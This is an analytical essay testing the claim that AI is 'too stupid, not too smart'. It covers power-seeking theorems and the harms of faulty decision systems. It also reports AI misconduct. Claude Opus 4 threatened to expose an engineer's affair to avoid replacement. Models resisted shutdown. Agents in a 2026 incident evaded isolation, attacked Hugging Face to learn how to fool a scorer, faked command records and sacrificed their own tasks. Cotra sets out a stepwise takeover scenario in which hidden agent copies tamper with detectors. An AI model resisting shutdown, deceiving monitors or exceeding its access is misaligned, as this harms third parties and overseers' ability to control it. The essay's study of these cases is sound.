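where V*(s) is the most reward that the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The average runs over all the reward functions that the agent might have. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is higher on average.

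A small example illustrates what they prove about shutdown. An agent can end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, or in room A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these states, one to each. Being switched off gets the top reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 an agent that cares about the long run does best by avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of reshuffling them favour avoiding any one permanent state as favour ending up in it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to stay alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

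The proof assumes a finite world and an agent that follows the best possible plan. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in real tasks usually lack some information, that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad attacks the method of counting. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of 97 states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. There are now 100 permanent states, and only three are rooms. If all the rewards are different, the highest is in Dreamland in 97% of the reshufflings. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and count sheep forever.

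If that is right, the danger has a very easy solution. A defender of the theorem would probably reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all 97 states are pointless and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it no longer relies on counting states. Once the agent's actual values matter more than the number of states, the fact that "off" is a single state no longer tells us much, since an agent acts on the goals it has rather than a reshuffled version of them.

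I think this rules out using the theorem to predict what a trained system will do, but Russell's robot example doesn't depend on the theorem.

 It starts with one particular goal out in the world, and a robot can't deliver coffee while it is switched off or counting sheep.

### How much power an agent would want

Even a machine that protects its off switch may be a long way from threatening humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

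- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every rival, since they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad adds that a misaligned machine need not be dangerous, because its goals might be only slightly wrong. For example, it might care a little too much about people drinking green tea.

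Gallow tests the claim that many agents would pursue power by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that she is more likely than chance would suggest to make choices that leave less to luck, keep her desires as they are, and give her more options later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

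Philosophers still dispute parts of this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove one of Gallow's three tendencies. Gallow also thinks an agent can have more choices without having more power. Thorstad cites his suggestion that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

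Gallow recognises that random desires are a strange model of a commercial AI system. Developers train a system for particular tasks, which makes bizarre goals less likely. But money, computing power and continued operation are unusually useful for many of those tasks, such as increasing a company's profits, while a system with a random desire might have no use for any of them.

Gallow disputes Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence, and he and Thorstad give good reasons to doubt that anybody has shown this. The control premise is weaker, because it is only about what might happen, and a gap in the argument that catastrophe is probable does not show that it won't happen. The risk depends on whether a capable system would also have scruples, like Thorstad's about the bank, and whether they would hold in situations unlike its training. Gallow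 says that finding out will take less speculation and more careful empirical work.

### Models that act against instructions

In a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Brookings notes that the model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic reported that it did so 84% of the time in a version where the replacement shared the model's values.

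Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when their instructions told them not to. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of runs.

Critics reasonably object that these scenarios are artificial. Anthropic deliberately left Claude with little choice except to threaten the engineer or accept its replacement, whereas a real assistant could usually do something less drastic. A model might also treat such a neat story as fiction and play the villain. In a follow-up study by Anthropic, Claude made the threat in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. One would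 expect the opposite if Claude were only playing a part, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why it acts.

Unclear instructions may explain some of the results. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated an early version of Palisade's test and found that the interference stopped once they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Domingos could take this as support, since the models then did what people told them. But people often give conflicting instructions and don't realise it until something goes wrong.

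These experiments count against the claim that a machine will resist people only if somebody builds in a survival instinct. They don't show that any model has a lasting wish to survive, and threatening one fictional engineer is very far from Thorstad's third claim. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during an evaluation, so the evidence no longer comes only from invented ones.

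If machines get their aims from the way people build and train them, as Domingos and LeCun believe, people could choose to build machines without aims. Bengio proposed this at a summit in Delhi, where he said AI systems should make predictions without having goals, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Such a system could estimate whether a drug will work without a stake in the answer. But customers also want AI that sets up the trial, runs it and writes up the results, and companies are building agents to do that.

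## How incompetent systems cause harm

Domingos worries less about machines with aims of their own than about the machines people already rely on. He told Kwang (2018), in *A world ruled by robots*, that people increasingly put AI in control of important things although it makes mistakes and has no common sense. His "too stupid" argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computers already make or shape decisions about credit, jobs, benefits and medical care.
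2. They rely on crude models of people and have no common sense, so they make mistakes that a sensible person wouldn't.
3. People defer to them, so many of the mistakes stand.
4. Incompetent machines are therefore already doing great harm.
5. The remedy is to make the machines smarter.

Plenty of evidence shows that computers shape such decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages for *Against Predictive Optimization*. They found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making decisions about the person based on that prediction. Such systems help decide who gets bail, which families social workers investigate and who gets a job interview. The lender Upstart claims to fully automate more than 75% of its loan decisions. The makers of Velogica, a life-insurance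 system, say that people assess fewer than 5% of applications. Both figures are sales claims and may be exaggerated.

Domingos also illustrated the machines' lack of common sense in 2018, writing that an AI might mistake somebody crossing the street for a plastic bag in the wind. Much of the software that makes decisions about people is cruder. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many public agencies' "intelligent" systems are simple models built from hand-written rules, and that some use no machine learning. Domingos's slogan covers these too, since it is about computers in general. But progress in AI won't improve an old set of rules unless the agency replaces it.

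A machine's mistakes can cost people income when officials defer to it. In 2011, Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some of them suddenly lost much of their allowance, and when the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. Its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical figures, and had then used the rest. People could appeal, but the officials hearing appeals said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result. The economist Gary Smith wrote in Mind Matters in 2019 that the real danger came from people wrongly believing that computers are cleverer than humans.

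A faulty program can harm more people than a careless official because it repeats the same mistake in every file in the state, not only in those one person handles.

### How an accurate detector accuses mostly innocent people

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them are cheating. A fraud detector is right about 95% of the cheats and 95% of the honest claimants. It flags 950 of the 1,000 cheats, but it also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants, which is 4,950 people. Only 16% of the people it flags have cheated. (A detector that never flagged anybody would be right about 99% of claimants, so a high accuracy figure means little by itself.)

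| Accuracy on both groups | Cheats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 99% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |

Domingos could use this table to support his remedy, because a better detector accuses far fewer innocent people. But the share of accused people who are innocent also depends on how common fraud is. If only 0.1% of claimants cheat, the 95% detector flags 95 cheats and 4,995 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags have cheated.

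American courts have had a similar problem with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps judges decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that the tool's risk thresholds therefore led courts in those places to detain too many people.

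The harm also depends on what happens after the detector flags someone. If an investigator looks at every flagged claim afresh and is also right 95% of the time, she wrongly upholds about 248 accusations against innocent people instead of 4,950. If she accepts the computer's answer without looking in 80% of cases, she wrongly upholds about 4,000, and the detector's test results would not reveal this increase.

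Britain's Home Office had no effective second check when it investigated cheating in English-language tests. BBC journalists had exposed real cheating in 2014, and the testing company then used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for somebody else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, leaving 3% free of suspicion. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If that means the share of invalid results that were wrong, the company wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,000 people. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though most did so without disproving the accusation of cheating.

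### Products that do not work

Raji and colleagues give the scholarly version of the "too stupid" argument. They think researchers, journalists and policymakers usually assume that an AI product works and argue about whether it is fair, transparent or open to misuse, when they should first ask whether it works at all. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with help from journalists, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes.

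| Class of failure | What it includes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Tasks with no logical basis, or for which the necessary data cannot exist | Software meant to detect "criminality" from a face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor execution, missing safety features | A smoke alarm that a stray movement could switch off |
| Failures after release | Unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks, unexpected uses | Las Vegas police ran face searches with unsuitable photographs |
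| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about what a product can do | An "AI" accounting service whose books were mostly the work of human accountants |

In the prologue to *The Master Algorithm*, Domingos imagines crime falling because the police use statistical learning to choose where to patrol. Raji and colleagues consider predictive policing practically impossible. The software would need accurate records of where crimes happen, but police records also reflect where officers patrol and which victims report crimes. A better algorithm can correct for some of this with other data, such as surveys of victims, but it can't recover crimes that nobody recorded.

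The 283 cases show how AI products fail, but not how often. A database of incidents leaves out products that work, so the claim that deployed systems "often" don't work needs other evidence. Domingos called the damage from unintelligent AI "immeasurable", but nobody has added it up.

Raji and colleagues also use their evidence against worries about superintelligence. They call the fear of losing control of a very intelligent agent "extremely premature" because it assumes that developers can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective and only have to choose a good one. This criticism is fair for examples like Russell's coffee robot, which pursues its objective perfectly. But the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests worries people because its developers failed to give it the objective they wanted. If developers can't get machines to do what they are told, more capable machines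 will not necessarily be easier to control.

### Four well-known cases

The best-documented failures come from the 2010s, and their owners have since withdrawn or changed most of the systems.

| System | What went wrong | Scale | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, MIDAS | It flagged honest claimants as frauds | Over 20,000 people | In 2015 the state stopped letting it find fraud without human review; in 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement |
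| Dutch fraud detection for childcare benefits | Officials relied on a predictive algorithm and incorrect data | About 30,000 parents | The cabinet resigned in 2021; the government offered victims at least €30,000 each |
| Epic's model for predicting sepsis | It was much less accurate than the company had claimed | Hundreds of American hospitals | Epic stopped selling a single version for all hospitals |
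| Optum's ImpactPro, which picks patients for extra care | It predicted costs instead of medical need | Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify | Researchers and the maker found that a different target removed most of the bias |

Brian Russell, one of the people Michigan's system flagged, had to file for bankruptcy while supporting two young children. The state cleared him two years later. Correcting a decision doesn't necessarily undo its effects, and average error rates don't measure how much harm each error causes.

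In the Netherlands, some parents ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros and had no effective way to challenge the decisions. The algorithm that picked the files was only part of the problem, because officials demanded back the whole benefit for small paperwork mistakes. That practice would have ruined families even if a clerk had picked the files by hand.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to catch it early. Epic, which supplies hospitals' record systems, released a model to predict sepsis in 2017, claiming an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021, after hospitals had been using the model for four years, an outside study measured an AUC of 0.63, which is closer to a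 coin toss than to Epic's best figure.

ImpactPro's failure was different because the model may have predicted its target well. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost. Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists and costs $8,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting to a clinic and costs $3,000. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first above the second. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. They calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically qualifying for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

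### Newer systems and newer mistakes

Language models have changed the kinds of mistakes computers make. Raji and colleagues describe a Google search for what to do during a seizure that displayed a list of things not to do. Today's models process the word "not" far better, but they make other errors, which appear in the same confident prose as the rest of their output.

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The fine was widely reported, but lawyers and people representing themselves kept making the same mistake. By the end of 2025, a database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions in which courts had dealt with invented material.

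The number of false citations in legal briefs can grow even as models improve. If a new model invents citations a tenth as often but people use it for twenty times as many briefs, the number of false citations doubles. Better models also don't correct the mistake of filing a brief without looking up the cases. Looking them up takes minutes, so this is the kind of work that Domingos says people can easily check.

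Some of the harms linked to chatbots are much more serious. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility but has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a person in crisis may be most likely to have. Whatever the courts decide, this kind of failure differs from a crude formula's, because a chatbot has to be quite capable before anybody confides in it.

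Reported incidents are also rising. According to Stanford's AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Sceptics should cite this figure carefully, because it depends on what journalists report and includes deepfakes, where the software often did exactly what its user wanted. It also doesn't account for the number of people using AI, which grew quickly over the same period.

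The 2026 Live Science opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* makes a recent version of Domingos's argument. It says people should worry most about "incomplete intelligences" with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure. It also predicts that companies will dismiss workers long before AI can replace them, because executives mistake fluent language for dependable work.

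### Whether smarter machines are the remedy

Domingos repeated his slogan at a talk in New York in October 2019, recorded in FirstMark's *Fireside Chat*. According to notes published by the host, Data Driven NYC, he said that because computers make decisions about us, people need to make AI more competent and stop it from being a black box. He goes further in his essay, writing of AI systems, "The more powerful we can make them, the better."

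More capable systems would fix many of the failures above. They can read messy medical notes, tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag and detect that two-thirds of a dataset makes no sense. They would also improve some predictions, although nobody knows by how much. Wang and colleagues argue that events in a person's life are hard to predict with or without machine learning, since they depend partly on things that haven't happened yet. For example, a man's ability to repay a loan may depend on whether his employer closes next year.

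Wang and colleagues list seven flaws in predictive optimization that they think better engineering can't easily fix. The limits of prediction are one of them. Several others arise from what people ask the system to do and how they use its answers:

- The target may be wrong. A better version of ImpactPro would have predicted costs more accurately and still have passed over the same patients.
- A correct prediction may lead to a bad decision. If a judge sets a higher bail because a tool predicts reoffending, and the defendant loses his job because he can't pay, the bail itself may make reoffending more likely. The judge needs to know what each possible decision would cause, and the tool predicts only what tends to happen.
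- People may change their behaviour to suit the score. One proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them. Younger patients would have ranked higher, so somebody with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after them.
- People may have no way to appeal. Providing one takes staff and time, which eats into the savings that made the system attractive.

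Domingos has a good reply about wrong targets. He complained to Kwang that machines take people too literally, and a truly intelligent machine would understand that a hospital wants to help the sickest patients. A current language model could probably spot the problem with ImpactPro if shown the design. But that helps only if the owner wants to know. Indiana's governor kept an automated welfare system going although denials of applications had risen by 54%, and Raji and colleagues warn that agencies can use such systems as smokescreens for unpopular policies. An agency that wants to cut spending may be happy with a system that wrongly turns people away, and a smarter machine that served the agency faithfully would be better at turning them away.

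Improving a system can also make it do more harm for a while, if users' trust grows faster than its competence. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and its users, who have learned to be wary, catch 80% of them, so ten get through. The developer then reduces the mistakes to 20, but users relax and catch only 20% of them, so 16 get through. These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement would outweigh any loss of care. Domingos recognises the danger himself, and writes that people's first duty is to avoid trusting AI "beyond their years".

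He is less consistent about explanations. At the talk in New York he wanted AI to stop being a black box, but he also said that accuracy and explainability trade off against each other, and that people have to learn to live with machines they don't understand. Somebody appealing against a decision needs to know the reason for it. If the most competent systems are also the hardest to explain, his remedy makes appeals harder. (Idaho's formula was a secret for legal reasons, though, and was simple enough to criticise once the state disclosed it.)

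Critics of these systems also have to compare them with people. The psychologist Paul Meehl found in 1954 that simple statistical formulas predicted at least as well as trained clinicians in nearly all the studies he reviewed. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the ImpactPro study with Obermeyer, later argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Researchers could test ImpactPro on thousands of patients, find the fault and propose a different prediction target, which they couldn't have done with the private hunches of a thousand doctors. This is a strong argument for using algorithms that outsiders can test, but it doesn't help the many people affected by decisions from systems that nobody has tested.

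The "too stupid" diagnosis can therefore lead to remedies other than Domingos's, which is to build better machines. Wang and colleagues would treat predictive optimization as illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids the seven flaws. Raji and colleagues would treat AI like medicines or aircraft, and have regulators use consumer-protection law against companies that sell products that don't work. These critics want people to stop using bad systems. They and Domingos could both be right, but only the critics' approach helps someone an existing system has wrongly accused.

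### Whether incompetence can be catastrophic

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

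As with the fraud detector, most of a warning system's alarms can be false even if it never misses an attack. If false alarms come once every three years and real attacks once every 300, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. Petrov's sense that the report was implausible was therefore an important part of the safeguard, and an automatic response would have removed it.

Petrov didn't have the authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. Nobody knows whether a nuclear war in 1983 would have permanently ruined humanity's prospects, let alone caused extinction. But the satellite system still created some risk of a catastrophe on that scale, even though it wasn't intelligent. So even if Domingos is right that machines are too stupid, that alone doesn't show that they pose no existential risk.

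Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that existential catastrophe from AI could also be "accumulative". In this scenario, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, which it would once have survived, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most discussions of existential risk from AI are instead about a "decisive" event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

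She describes the process in four stages. First, something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one model. The problem then spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Its effects grow as each system builds on the errors of the last, or as the consequences feed back to where they started. Finally, the network passes a threshold and changes abruptly. The earlier stages have already occurred on a small scale in power failures and automated trading.

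Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Several of these harms come from competent AI. A system has to be capable to write persuasive propaganda or help somebody design a pathogen. Her account therefore supports Domingos's claim that present harms matter, but not his view that stupidity is the main problem.

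The weakest point of this thought experiment is its assumption that damage builds up faster than people repair it. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100. If disruptions remove five points a year and repairs restore four, it falls to 50 in half a century. If repairs can restore six, damage doesn't accumulate. People often do respond to failures, as Michigan and the Netherlands eventually did, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Whether repairs will keep up is an empirical question that she doesn't try to answer.

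A collapse must also be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death and recovered. According to Live Science, cyberattacks could do extraordinary financial damage without threatening humanity's existence. Much of the world depends only loosely on frontier AI and would survive the failure of servers in rich countries. This is reassuring for now, but less so as more countries connect their power, food and banking systems to the same few models.

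An incompetent system can do more damage when people give it more control, and they give more control to systems that usually work. Nobody would have let a chatbot from 2019 run a power grid. A much better system might run one well for ten years, while the operators who could run it by hand retired, and then fail in a storm unlike any in its training data. Making machines smarter, as Domingos advises, could therefore make the worst accidents more serious even as ordinary mistakes become rarer.

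## The 2026 agent break-ins and how each side reads them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, data and code for developers, without being told to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation. Sceptics such as LeCun blame careless engineers, while people who worry about losing control of AI think this was a small-scale example of it. The incident is therefore a good test of the claim that AI is "too stupid, not too smart".

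### What the agents did

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed environments that should have kept them off the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

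Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

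The trouble usually started with an impossible task. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and came to a different conclusion. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without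 attacking Hugging Face.

These conclusions about motives are provisional. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis because there was so much material. OpenAI was also allowed to remove non-public information from their report, although they say it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The dates come from OpenAI's report.

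| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut that system down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
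| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and starts to contain them |

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in another case, in May, OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI kept this quiet for weeks after finding out. Some of the agents posed as the site's administrator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

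### Blaming the engineers

LeCun told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", inside sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also holds OpenAI's management responsible.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, gave a fuller version in an interview with Mounk. Kaplan doesn't think AI is weak, and has even argued that AGI may already exist. But he called the incident "a total failure of the test environment" and said that the words that came to mind were "incompetence and negligence". He had three main arguments:

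- OpenAI had disabled the models' safety controls. That is reasonable in a test, but if engineers cut a car's brake line to see what happens, nobody should be surprised when it crashes.
- The thousand agents were one program, which OpenAI ran many times in parallel to save time. People who picture a thousand conspirators have misunderstood this.
- The program has no intentions of its own, and words such as "collaborate" and "break out" wrongly suggest that it does.

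Kaplan accepts that these products can do a lot of damage and need proper controls. He compares them to a toy that a child unexpectedly chokes on. But he thinks AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land tomorrow.

He is mostly right that the agents were copies, although two different models took part. Being copies doesn't make their coordination harmless, because OpenAI had separated the copies so that each would work alone, and together they achieved things that none could have managed by itself. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, shares his objection to describing software as if it were a person and calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but also finds it worrying that agents impersonated people.

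In October, Etzioni debated the incident with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI. They disagreed about whether it was human error or rogue AI, according to *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026). They agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

OpenAI's later tests give the human-error view some support. When its researchers ran the models with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both figures are the company's own estimates, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

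LeCun's account of the 2026 break-ins fits badly with an argument he made three years earlier. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that people would not lose control of AI by accident, because they "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. The harm in 2026 came from OpenAI testing a model, not releasing it. He could answer that he had expected such testing, but his earlier argument relied on competent people building the sandboxes, and he now says they didn't.

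### Reading the break-in as a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was more worried after the investigation than before it. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and tried to steal answers. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she says that six months earlier a typical reported case was a single agent altering a test to make it pass. Compared with those cases, she writes, this one feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

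Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some ended their runs early to do it. Others tried to alter the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. The investigators found only small trials of this, but better disguises would have been harder to find.

Cotra describes how a later group might go further:

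1. Agents secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. She thinks leading models will probably be able to do this within six months.
2. They bring newer, more capable models into the group and tamper with the systems that are meant to detect them.
3. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the development of new models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, and the group uses this to take power.

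Chris Painter, METR's president, was more restrained when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, wrote that policymakers needed reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". He told the senators that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. He said these agents work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor them. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

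At the same hearing, Kokotajlo testified that companies that automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said people would then be like the board of a company whose staff are all AIs, depending on those AIs to explain what was going on.

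Painter's point about supervision is the easiest of these to check, and OpenAI's timeline supports it. Staff looked into the agents' activity twice before the break-in, but the leaders in charge of security incidents didn't understand that the agents were exchanging messages. Cotra and Kokotajlo use the incident only as a starting point for forecasts.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

OpenAI was probably careless, in the ordinary sense of the word. It gave agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Even a careful company might have missed the flaws the agents used,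 which nobody had known about, but it would have stopped the tests until it understood how agents it meant to isolate were communicating.

No court has ruled on this. A campaign group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, wants AI companies to pay for damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do.

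A company can be careless with a harmless AI agent or a dangerous one, so its carelessness alone doesn't show how worried people should be. That also depends on what the agent could do, which sceptics tend not to ask once they have blamed the company.

### Did the agents do what OpenAI wanted?

LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do depends on what "asked" means. If OpenAI asked for as many passing scores as possible, cheating was a way to get them. But each agent was instructed to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program, not to break into another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

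Training helps explain why. OpenAI found that the main model had sometimes got high scores in training by cheating or probing systems it was supposed to leave alone. The high scores reinforced this behaviour, which became more common as training went on. Domingos is therefore right that the aims came from people, but the problem is the same as in the boat race, except that this time outsiders had to clean up afterwards.

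The sacrifices are harder to fit into LeCun's account. An agent that gives up its own task to help the others isn't doing what its operator asked, even in the narrow sense of getting a high score. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which models learned to work in teams. That explanation is plausible and doesn't require agents to have feelings about their peers, but it still means the agents had learned to pursue something other than their individual scores, which nobody had planned for this test.

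None of this implies malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence also doesn't point to a lasting wish for power. Disabling the scorer was useful for passing the test, an ordinary case of instrumental convergence.

### Did the harm require high ability?

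The agents of July 2026 found weaknesses that their human operators had missed, shared what they learned and kept working for days. OpenAI says they successfully attacked well-defended systems. They also took advantage of other people's ordinary carelessness, but they had to notice it first. A chatbot from 2023 could have run in the same insecure sandbox for a month without hurting anybody. A less capable system would therefore have done less harm, which makes this case different from that of the crude formulas that have wrongly cut people's benefits.

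Domingos could still call the agents stupid in one respect, since they went to enormous trouble to get around a check that apparently didn't exist. If they had known that, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated, and OpenAI might have believed the scores. Greater intelligence would have corrected their mistake about the scorer but given them no reason to take the test honestly.

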